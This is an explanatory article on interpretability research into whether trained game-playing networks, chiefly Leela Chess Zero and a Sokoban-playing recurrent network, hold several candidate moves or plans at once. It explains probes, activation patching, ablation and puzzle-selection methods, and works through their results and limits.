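# Parallel representation of several candidate moves or plans in trained agents

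## What it means for a network to hold several plans at once

A neural network that plays a game takes in a position and outputs a move. In between, it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers can record and alter. Studies published since 2024 have found information about future moves in these numbers, such as where a chess piece will land two turns later or which way a box will move across a puzzle board. A network has parallel representation when it represents two or more competing future moves or plans at the same time, including some it does not end up selecting. A network could instead represent only the one it selects, or none at all.

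The question grew out of a dispute over whether trained networks search internally. Ordinary chess programs search explicitly, by generating possible moves, working out what could follow, and picking the move with the best prospects. But some networks play well without such a program. The network inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a leading chess engine, reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when it picks each move after a single run through its layers. Training may have built something like search into the network, or the network may have learned a great many rules of thumb that don't require looking ahead, such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela uses information about its own later moves in some difficult positions. However, they followed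 a single line of play in each position and did not test whether Leela compares lines.

There is a similar argument about a network that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Arthur Guez and colleagues, who designed it, reported in 2019 that it solved more levels when given extra time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues asked in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) whether this came from real planning or from complicated learned heuristics. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues made the number of plans part of the evidence in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), where they defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. Not all other authors share this definition.

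### A box with two routes

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Suppose a box's target is two squares down and two squares to the right, with a wall on the square midway between them. The box has two shortest routes: down, down, right, right, or right, right, down, down. The agent stands diagonally above and to the left of the box. One step right puts it above the box, ready to push down, and one step down puts it to the left of the box, ready to push right, so neither route has an advantage.

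The numbers that the agent's network computes while processing a level are its activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. The Sokoban network in these studies runs its three layers three times before each step the agent takes, and each of these rounds is called a tick. Its activations form stacks of grids that match the board, so the numbers about a given square are at that square's position in each grid. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that many of these grids, which they call path channels, each represent a direction of travel. A high value at a square in a "down" grid means that the agent will push a box down from that square. The down-first route would show up as high "down" values on the box's square and the square below it, followed by high "right" values on the bottom-left corner and the square beside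 it.

The network's output is its policy, a probability for each available move. Here the policy might give 50% to stepping right and 50% to stepping down.

Most networks are harder to interpret than this one. When no single activation has a plain meaning, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen fact from the activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. It did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the information, rather than the probe working it out itself.

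Activation patching goes further by changing the computation. A researcher makes a copy of the level with a wall on the last square that the box crosses before the target on the right-first route. The researcher runs the network on both levels, then runs it again on the original level while replacing the activations at the top-right corner with those from the altered level. The corner looks the same in both levels, so any difference in its activations must come from what the network has computed about the rest of the board. If the agent becomes less likely to step down, which is how the right-first route begins, then the network was using that information. The chess studies measure such changes in log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the move's probability. For example, a fall of 2 in log odds reduces p from 50% to about 12%.

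Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying an activation from the altered run into the original tests whether it was necessary for the original behaviour, while copying from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. An activation can pass one test and fail the other.

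Ablation is a cruder method that sets a component or connection to zero to see what depended on it. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with this same choice between down-then-right and right-then-down. At the first tick, the path channels represented both routes at similar strength. Connections between the channels let each direction suppress the others on the same square, and within two steps the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. When they zeroed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

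### What can pass for several plans

A policy that splits evenly between two moves is weak evidence of two plans, because a policy covers only the next move and a plan, in the sense used here, continues past it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela learned to match the share of visits that an external search program had given to each move. An even split may therefore mean only that the search tended to visit both moves in similar-looking positions. In the Sokoban example, the network could give 50% to each step because it registers free floor on two sides of the box, without having computed anything about the corners. Conversely, a network whose final policy puts 99% on one move may still have represented the other route in full in an earlier layer.

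A network can consider two plans in turn without ever holding both at once. To hold both, it must represent them in its activations at the same layer or the same tick. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to follow an agent's plans through a level, and found that the network first routed one box down and right, then later replaced that route with another. In another level, with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps along the right-hand one, walked back to the start and went left. Taufeeque and colleagues took the first case as some evidence that the network considers more than one plan, but they found no sign of simultaneous plans. Similarly, Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of Leela into a policy and found that the preferred move changed from layer to layer within a single forward pass.

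The plans must also be alternatives to one another. A standard Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets, so any full solution contains several routes, and the agent will carry out all of them as parts of one plan. Bush and colleagues report that their agent works forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel, which they describe in one place as extending many parts of its plan and in another as extending multiple plans. The difference matters, since routes for different boxes are not alternatives merely because the network develops them together. Even two directions stored for one square can be compatible. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) report that when one box is due to cross a square going right and another is due to cross it later going down, the network keeps the second crossing in separate long-term channels until the first is over. Similarly, in chess, the first and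 third moves of one line may both be detectable in the activations, but they belong to a single plan.

The last confusion is between information that a probe can decode and information that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid, then probed and patched the parts of its activations that corresponded to the shapes. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from these activations with more than 90% accuracy, but patching them did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but patching changed the answer. So a probe can detect information that no longer affects the answer and miss information that does.

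Surplus information of this kind seems to be normal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews probing studies in which language models' activations held information that their outputs did not reveal, including the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the features a probe relied on into those that also drove the model's output and those that did not. Removing features of the first kind flipped the output substantially more often than removing an equal number of the second. A decoded trace of a rejected route could likewise have no influence on the agent's choice. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. Bush and colleagues dealt with this problem by intervening. When they wrote "never" onto the squares of a short route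 and a direction onto the start of a longer one, the agent often took the longer route.

### Four hypotheses

The two routes in the Sokoban example separate at the first push. By the time the box reaches a corner, they have nothing in common until they meet at the target, so the corners are a good place to distinguish between the main hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What the activations hold | Effect of disturbing the route not taken |
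|---|---|---|
| One line only | The push at one corner, from the moment any route appears | None |
| Several lines that soon collapse to one | The pushes at both corners early on, then at one | Can change the choice early, but not late |
| Several lines kept to the end | The pushes at both corners up to the last tick or layer | Can change the choice late as well |
| No lines, only shallow patterns that suggest moves | Neither corner's push, beyond what the board itself gives away | None that is specific to the route |

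Judging by the activations alone, the level that Taufeeque and colleagues built fits the second row, and cutting the suppressing connections moves it to the third. This is only one level in one network, and other networks, or other positions given to the same network, may well fit different rows. Jenner and colleagues, for example, do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, since even people can judge many positions at a glance.

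The fourth hypothesis is the hardest to rule out, because a model that relies on patterns can appear to plan ahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a game like tic-tac-toe wrote out its reasoning before each move. On one board with six empty squares, it wrote that only one was empty, miscounted the pieces, and still chose an optimal move. On another, it also described the board incorrectly, but wrote an explicit plan in which its next move would force the opponent to block and so lead to a win. The paper concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt and not searching from the position it described. Written plans are therefore poor evidence about what happens in the activations.

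Studies of activations face a milder form of the same difficulty. Jenner and colleagues tried to reduce it by using a weaker chess network as a filter. They kept only puzzles that the weaker network failed to solve, and for patching they chose small changes to the board that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. Simple patterns should be available to both networks, so whatever remains is more likely, though not certain, to involve look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work on Leela to longer lines and alternative moves, but concedes that the results cannot definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

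### What a convincing demonstration needs

To show that a network holds several plans at once, a study needs two continuations that cannot both happen. It must track each beyond its first move, find that the network represents both at the same stage of computation on the same input, and show that each affects the network's choice.

In the Sokoban example, that means finding "right" active at the bottom-left corner and "down" active at the top-right corner, in one level and at one tick. It must be a single level because an average over many levels would show both corners active even if the network held only one route in each level. The researcher would then weaken the trace at each corner separately. Weakening it at the top-right corner should make the agent less likely to take the right-first route and more likely to take the other, and weakening it at the bottom-left corner should do the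 reverse. Interfering with squares on neither route should have little effect.

Cruz designed a test of this kind for chess. It uses positions where Leela gives a probability of around one half to each of two first moves, and where each move leads to its own continuation. The player's pieces land on four different squares, 1A and 3A on the first and third moves of line A, and 1B and 3B on the same moves of line B (the second move is the opponent's reply). The altered boards used for patching are compatible with both lines. The test measures whether disturbing 3B raises the odds of playing 1A, and whether disturbing 3A raises the odds of playing 1B. Disturbing 1B would shift probability towards 1A under any of the four hypotheses, because the two first moves compete for probability. An effect from 3B would suggest that something about the later course of line B bears on the present decision.

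Negative results need more caution than positive ones, because competing plans may be present only briefly. The 2024 and 2025 Sokoban papers examined the same trained network, but the earlier one found no simultaneous plans, while the later one found two routes active at the first tick. The discrepancy may be partly due to which steps each study examined. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of every episode from the data for their 2024 probes, reasoning that the plan was still forming. In the level with two equal routes, the network settled on one within two steps.

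## Leela's chess network and the single best line

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence that Leela's network holds one line in the positions they studied. Researchers needed this evidence before they could ask whether a chess network holds several lines at once, and Cruz and Sandmann et al. both later built on the methods. However, the way Jenner and colleagues selected their positions would have made a second line very hard to detect.

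### The network without its search program

When Leela plays as a full engine, a search program uses the network to judge positions and decide which moves to explore. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search program, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single forward pass.

Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models. A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for it. Each of the network's 15 layers adds its results to these vectors, which are called the residual stream. Jenner and colleagues report that the network has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same network.

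Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other. After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using only the vectors of its source square, which the piece leaves, and its target square, where the piece lands. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the network might also store later moves on their own source and target squares.

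The network learned to match external searches that an earlier version of Leela had run, and those searches compared many lines. However, a network can learn to predict the outcome of a comparison without making the comparison itself.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with its principal line, the best play for both sides. This line is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply as the second. In one example, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate.

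The weaker network that they used to filter out easy puzzles was Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal line.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others failed because the weaker network could solve them.

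The filter also raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player has usually sacrificed a piece and the opponent has captured it, as in the example. The effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest. Jenner, one of the researchers, added on the forum LessWrong that the same mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The results therefore apply to a narrow class of sharp tactical positions.

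### Three lines of evidence

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept alterations that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected Little Demon 2. In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's destination and the black king. They then patched one square's vector at a time, in one layer, from the altered board into the original puzzle.

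In the early layers, the altered square mattered most because nothing else in the input differed. In the late layers, the first move's target square mattered most because the network computes that move's score from it. Surprisingly, the third move's target square had a large effect in the middle layers. In the example, this square is h4, where the rook will give checkmate two turns later.

Patching this square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to about 58%.

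For comparison, the researchers measured the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. The average of these maxima in layer 10 was 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. The third move's target square, which they had picked in advance, therefore mattered much more on average than the most sensitive of the 61 others. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner argued that this makes it unlikely that the third move's square matters for some simpler reason. He also acknowledged that the effects tend to be large where they appear but are absent in some of the filtered puzzles.

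The second line of evidence, on how this information reaches the present decision, comes from patching the attention heads one at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one of which controls how much the first move's target square takes in from the third move's target square. In L12H12, this weight was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles.

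In more than 10% of puzzles, setting only this weight to zero reduced the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to below about 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a future move to the square of the present one. This fits the patching results, in which the third move's square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

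However, L12H12 does not seem to be a general look-ahead mechanism. Cruz found that it matters mainly when the first two moves land on the same square, and more when the line ends in checkmate. When the first three moves land on three different squares, patching any single head has little effect. Jenner and colleagues also found that the head's other 4,095 attention weights together matter more than the single one in puzzles where the first two target squares differ.

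Other heads seem to work out what follows from a future move. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. They then took puzzles whose principal line continues past the third move. If the third move put a rook on h4, for instance, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except the one the rook had come from. Blocking the matching heads reduced the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

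The third line of evidence is a probe. It estimates the probability that the third move's target square, t₃, is a given square y, when the first move's target square, t₁, is already known:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the residual-stream vectors on the two squares, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the number c. The bracket gives each square a score, and the softmax converts the 64 scores into probabilities. The researchers modelled this formula on the way L12H12 compares two squares. After training on layer 12 activations from 70% of the puzzles, the probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy on the rest. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the same selection criteria again, they obtained 23,601 puzzles and a probe accuracy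 of 90%.

The probe alone does not show that Leela uses the information the probe finds. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but that random changes can do similar harm. The team also had not shown that adding a vector from the probe makes Leela switch moves. The case for look-ahead therefore depends on both the probe, which clearly concerns future moves, and the interventions, which clearly affect Leela's choice.

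### The opponent's reply

Patching the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had little effect, even though the reply is part of the principal line. The first two moves often share a target square, which could have hidden an effect, so Jenner and colleagues checked the puzzles in which the squares differ. The reply's square was still not especially important. Cruz found the same in longer lines, where neither the second nor the fourth move had a significant direct effect when it had a distinct target square.

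Jenner and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the reply is usually obvious, since they kept only puzzles where even Little Demon 2 could find it, so Leela may need to store little about it. Second, the same reply may also be right on the altered board, in which case patching would replace the information with something very similar.

The other explanation is that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not necessarily make the player's first move look worse. If the network no longer represented the pawn capture on g6, it might rate the knight move as highly as before, or higher. The experiment measures how far the correct move's log odds fall, so it could easily miss information about the opponent's best defence.

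In puzzles where five moves land on five different squares, Cruz trained probes on Leela that found the opponent's moves with high accuracy, generally peaking at layer 13. Some of this accuracy may come from the board itself, because probes on a random network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones. Cruz interprets the results as evidence that Leela encodes the opponent's moves but uses them less directly than the player's own. In a post about work with colleagues, Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, though the team did not study it systematically.

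The weak effect of the reply leaves it unclear how Leela represents a line. The network might work through the knight move, the capture and the checkmate in order. It might instead detect that a rook on h4 would give checkmate, and favour the knight move because it prepares this. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not show whether Leela prepares for an attractive later move in this way or considers several first moves and judges each by its follow-ups. Only the second method would require Leela to represent rival lines.

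### Why a second line would have stayed hidden

The selection rules that made the principal line easier to find also made rival lines less likely to appear. Each puzzle has only one winning first move, so Leela never had two good options. Requiring Leela to give the correct move at least 50% probability removed many positions where its probability was split among several moves, which are natural places to look for competing lines. The rules also required the opponent's reply to be nearly forced, which removed most branching on that side. Jenner explained to Filan that if the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one was played, and the researchers would not know which future move to look for.

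Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela failed to solve for a similar reason. Leela may well represent a wrong line when it fails, but they point out that there are many wrong lines and only one correct one. Sandmann and colleagues later avoided this problem by looking for the correct line in puzzles where Leela plays something else.

The same problem affects the solved puzzles, because Lichess records only the principal line. Suppose that in the example Leela also represented a tempting queen move, followed by a capture on f7. The square f7 would then be one of the 61 "other squares", and nothing would mark it as part of a rival line. If disturbing f7 had any effect, it should also make the knight move more likely, since the two lines compete. But the experiment was designed to find squares whose disturbance makes the correct move less likely, so it could miss a rival line in the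 same way as the opponent's best reply.

Patching an unlabelled square can reduce the correct move's odds even if the square isn't part of a line that Leela represented in the original puzzle. Cruz noticed that the effect of the remaining squares often rises sharply in the last layer, and that the square responsible was usually the target of the move Leela preferred on the altered board. In those cases, patching had brought in a preference from the altered board.

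The probe could not have found a rival line. It starts from the target square of Leela's preferred first move and is trained to put all the probability on one square. It makes no predictions about what would follow a different first move. An accuracy of 92% would therefore be expected whether Leela represented the principal line alone or alongside several others.

Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that "we do not test whether Leela compares multiple different lines of play", and they suggest that such a comparison might be called search. Their results count against the hypothesis that Leela represents no lines, at least in these puzzles. The results cannot show whether it represents only one line, several that soon narrow to one, or several to the end.

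### Look-ahead without comparison

In the post about the work with colleagues, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It would follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe by some rule of thumb. The filtered puzzles don't test this idea, because the promising line works in all of them.

Jenner nevertheless strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but calls the evidence anecdotal. One example, from the interview with Filan, involves a few puzzles in which either of two first moves could start a winning checkmate sequence. When the team interfered with one of these moves, Leela's evaluation of the position stayed high. When they interfered with both, Leela no longer rated the position as winning, and the combined effect was greater than the sum of the separate effects. One would expect this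 if the evaluation depended on the better of the two lines.

The trial is suggestive, but it involved only a few puzzles, and the two sequences ended in much the same way. It also measured Leela's estimate of its winning chances, not its choice of move. However, the estimate and the policy come from the same 15 layers, and Jenner and colleagues found broadly similar patching and ablation results for both. They did not run a full experiment because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically. Cruz later assembled about 600 positions with two plausible first moves.

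Some readers doubted that the experiments showed Leela representing even a single line. In the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, one argued that Leela may simply recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, and then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would still need information about h4, because the rook has to land there, so patching h4 would harm its play just as it harms Leela's.

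Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between memorised patterns and a general procedure for following moves, and guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that play a similar role in many different positions. Cruz's later work on the head L12H12 fits this view. The head responds only to certain arrangements of target squares, which resembles pattern recognition, but it responds to the same arrangement whether it occurs at the start of a line or several moves later.

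Another reader of the post argued that if a network can look ahead along one line in a forward pass, it should be able to examine several at once, much as a beam search extends a handful of the best candidates together. The reader asked whether anyone could find evidence of this in Leela, which would require positions with more than one line worth looking for.

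## Leela in positions with two good first moves

Cruz assembled puzzles in which a researcher can disturb one of two lines and measure the effect on the other, which is the kind of puzzle needed to answer the LessWrong reader's question.

The results are the most direct evidence so far that a chess network represents rival lines. Disturbing a square that matters only later in one line often makes Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. However, the experiment does not show that Leela compares the outcomes of the two lines, or that it represents both lines in any one position.

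### From four million puzzles to 609

Suppose White can play line A, a knight move to e5 (1A) followed by a capture on f7 (3A), or line B, a bishop move to b5 (1B) followed by a capture on c6 (3B). The labels in parentheses are the test's notation for the destination squares. Cruz searched 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles for positions with this structure.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3 | Makes both moves serious candidates |
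| After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 0.7, and then one third move at least 0.7 | Gives each first move a single known continuation |
| One of the two lines is the puzzle's principal line | Ensures that Leela is close to solving the puzzle |
| The principal line is three moves long and does not end in checkmate | Leaves no later squares to track, and avoids any special handling of checkmates |
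| 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B are four different squares | Separates their effects |
| Within each line, the reply and the third move land on different squares | Keeps the reply's effect out of the third move's |
| A weaker network gives the correct first move less than 0.05, but the reply more than 0.7 | Keeps the puzzle hard and the reply obvious |
| An altered board exists that spoils both first moves | Treats the two lines alike during patching |

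Only 609 puzzles remained, about one in 6,700.

The condition on the four squares also excludes puzzles whose two lines consist of the same two moves in opposite orders, such as knight then bishop and bishop then knight. In these puzzles, 1A would be the same square as 3B. The player would make both moves either way, so the lines are hardly competing plans.

The two first moves are "good" only according to Leela's policy. Each puzzle has only one winning first move, so one of the two must be a mistake. The policy still gives the mistake a probability of at least 0.3, and in some puzzles a higher probability than the other move.

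Cruz altered the boards by applying the rules that Jenner and colleagues used for single lines to both first moves. An alteration must lower Leela's rating of the move but not the weaker network's. It also must not make the player's position much better, because if the player can take a free queen, for example, every other move looks poor. The researcher then picks the alteration that meets these requirements and changes the weaker network's policy least.

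Because the altered board spoils both lines, a rise in A's odds is harder to dismiss as a side effect of copying activations from that board. If it spoiled only line B, almost any copied activation might favour A, simply because A would be the better move on that board. With both lines spoiled, a general leak of information from the altered board should make both moves less likely and favour some third move.

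### What disturbing each square did

Patching 1B consistently made Leela more likely to play move A, and patching 1A did the same for move B. Patching 3B often made move A more likely too, and patching 3A often did the same for move B. In the example, patching the vector for c6, where the bishop would capture two turns later, makes Leela more likely to move the knight first.

Cruz sorted the 609 puzzles by which moves land on the same square and plotted results for four groups, of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles (267 in total). Two of these groups are smaller than Cruz's minimum of 50 puzzles for the single-line analyses. The effects of 1B and 3B appeared strongest in groups where the attention head L12H12 also matters.

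In the group of 71, the opponent's reply lands on the same square whichever first move the player chooses, so the opponent may be making the same move in both lines. The player's own moves still land on four different squares, but the two lines may be more alike than the phrase "rival lines" suggests.

Each line in this test is three moves long, though Leela can represent longer ones. Cruz found that in most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's square noticeably affected the first move. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. These results give a rough limit on the length of a line, but they don't show whether Leela can represent two long lines at once, because each puzzle had only one labelled line.

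### The part of the effect that is automatic

A softmax turns Leela's scores for the legal moves, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one. If z_A is the logit of move A, then

log odds of A = z_A − log(sum of exp(z_m) over every other move m)

A move's log odds therefore depend on its competitors' logits as well as its own. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.48, and all other moves share the remaining 0.04. Lowering B's logit by 1 divides its weight by e, reducing it from 0.48 to about 0.18. The weights now add up to about 0.70, so the softmax rescales them to about 0.69 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.06 for the rest. A's log odds rise from about −0.08 to 0.80, although its own logit has not changed.

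This automatic gain depends on B's share of the probability not assigned to A. At the lower limit of the filter, where A and B each have probability 0.3 and other moves share the remaining 0.4, the same cut raises A's log odds by only about 0.32.

This arithmetic is enough to explain the 1B result. Leela's output stage scores each move from the vectors on its source and target squares, so disturbing b5 late in the network directly changes the logit of the bishop move to b5. When that logit falls, the softmax raises the probability of the knight move. Cruz takes the result to demonstrate "the model's ability to weigh immediate alternatives", but a network with this output stage would show the same effect even if it had no look-ahead.

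The 3B result is more informative because the output stage doesn't use the vector on c6 to score either the bishop move to b5 or the knight move to e5. If disturbing c6 shifts the balance between them, some layer must have carried information from c6 to a square that does affect their scores. Since c6 is involved only later in line B, Leela appears to use something about the line's later moves when choosing its current move. The softmax may still account for all of A's gain, but it cannot explain why disturbing c6 weakens B.

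However, c6 might matter for a simpler reason. Leela could have learned that a bishop on b5 is useful when there is a knight on c6, without representing the capture as a future move. Comparing 3B with other squares that the bishop would attack from b5, but that play no part in line B, would help separate these explanations.

The same arithmetic can also hide effects. If a patch lowers both logits by 1 in the example where each move has probability 0.48, A's log odds fall by only about 0.12, because the logit of its main competitor falls by the same amount. A square that both lines depend on would therefore look unimportant.

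This may be one reason why the effects were smaller than in single-line puzzles. Cruz attributes the difference largely to the split of probability between two lines, and adds that the split was noticeably uneven in half to two thirds of the puzzles. But a split alone does not weaken the effect of changing a move's own logit, because that change alters the move's log odds by the same amount at any probability. Damage shared between the lines would weaken the effect.

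### Two lines in one attention head

The attention head L12H12 gives a clue to how 3B affects the choice. Jenner and colleagues had found that it moves information from the third move's square to the first's. Cruz zeroed individual attention weights in this head and measured the effect on each line. When the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in both lines, the head appears to carry information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, but seemingly no significant information from 3A to 1B or from 3B to 1A. The head also favoured the principal line in puzzles where Leela preferred a different first move, as long as the squares fitted this pattern.

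This suggests that information about the follow-up in line B reaches the square of B's first move and raises that move's logit. Patching 3B would remove that information, lowering B's logit and giving A a larger share of the probability after the softmax. This explanation doesn't require the two lines to exchange information before the output stage. They might still interact in other heads, or in the two layers after L12H12, but the ablations of this head give no sign of it.

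Cruz got a less clear result from positions with two checkmates. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela's top two first moves both lead to checkmate on the third move. None of the four million Lichess puzzles seemed to qualify, so Cruz made some by hand.

In one of these positions, Leela preferred neither of the checkmating lines. L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of both, although weakly. Cruz then changed the board to make some competing rook moves less attractive. Leela now preferred the moves that lead to checkmate, and the head attended to their squares much more strongly. It connected the third square of each line with the first square of the same line (g8 with f7, and c8 with d7), but it also connected the third square of one line with the first square of the other.

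Cruz suggests that attention across lines reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines, but it could equally be a failure to keep them apart. A network that represents several lines has to keep each line's moves together somehow. If the head responds to any square where a checkmate is possible, a checkmate on g8 could support the first move on d7, even though that move does not lead to it. The evidence also comes from a few artificial boards of a kind that may never have appeared in Leela's training, and even on fairly simple ones Leela did not always choose a checkmating line.

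Cruz also found ten puzzles in which the first two moves are fixed, but the player can then give checkmate in either of two ways. In the puzzle with the strongest attention, both checkmates supported the same first move, though L12H12 contributed relatively little. The two lines are true alternatives, since only one of the checkmates can happen, but the network does not need to choose between them yet, and representing both would strengthen the present move.

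### Scores without a comparison of outcomes

A network that compares the values of two lines has to estimate how good the position is at the end of each and prefer the better one. The 3B result is compatible with this, but also with a cruder method. Leela might add a fixed bonus to the bishop move whenever a capture on c6 looks possible afterwards, whether that capture would win a knight or lose the bishop. Disturbing c6 would then remove the bonus, making B less likely and A more likely, which would produce the same pattern in Cruz's measurements.

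Two findings give some reason to doubt that Leela's policy rests on a full comparison of values. Jenner and colleagues note that Leela plays better if, instead of playing the policy's top move, a program tries every legal move and picks the one after which the network's estimate of its winning chances is highest. This extra step would not help if the policy already contained an equally good comparison. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles where Leela settles on the correct move partway through its layers but finally plays another, and found that its estimate favours the position after the correct move in 97% of cases. In both cases the network evaluates the later position as a new input, so neither result rules out a rougher comparison within the original forward pass.

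Recording logits as well as log odds would show where the two lines compete. If patching 3B lowers only B's logit, then A and B compete only in the softmax. The ratio of A's probability to a third move's can be used for the same check, because it changes only if one of those two moves' logits changes. In the worked example, A is 12 times as likely as all the minor moves together, both before and after the cut to B. If patching 3B changed that ratio, it must have changed the logit of A or of at least one minor move.

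Scoring the lines separately could still amount to comparing them if each score reflected the value of its line. Testing this would require pairs of positions in which line B visits the same squares but leads to different results. For instance, the bishop might capture a knight on c6 safely in one position and be recaptured in the other. If B's score reflects its value, copying the c6 vector between the two positions should change B's logit in line with what the capture gains. Varying only the captured piece would be a weaker test, because a shallow pattern can depend on which piece stands on c6.

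A researcher could also use the puzzles to extend the informal trial that Jenner described to Filan, in which Leela's evaluation collapsed only after the team had interfered with both of two winning first moves. The researcher would disturb 3A alone, 3B alone and then both, and check whether the estimated chance of winning again falls much further when both are disturbed. Disturbing both is essential because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains, corrupting one component may have no visible effect when either of two is enough to produce a result. The trial would need puzzles in which Leela rates both lines as winning, even though only one of them is.

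### From averages to single positions

Cruz's curves are averages over each group of puzzles, so they can suggest that Leela represents two lines in each position when it represents only one. If Leela represented only line A in half the puzzles and only line B in the other half, patching 3B might raise A's log odds by 0.6 in the second half and do nothing in the first, for an average of 0.3. Patching 3A would raise B's log odds by 0.3 on average for the same reason. A network that represented both lines in every puzzle, with effects of 0.3 each, would produce the same averages.

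The labels partly guard against this possibility. Line A is the one whose first move Leela gives a higher probability, so patching 3B should have little effect if Leela represents only that line. But in the positions the experiment was meant to capture, the two moves are almost equally likely, so the labels are close to arbitrary and Leela might represent either line alone.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied individual positions in BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained simpler components to imitate the network's layers. These components break the computation into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "squares that the player's bishop can reach". They then removed features one at a time to trace which ones influence a given move and each other.

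In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Lin and colleagues traced a separate pathway of features for each of the three moves. A reliable comparison of their outcomes would favor the checkmate, so these pathways do not show that BT4 compares the moves reliably.

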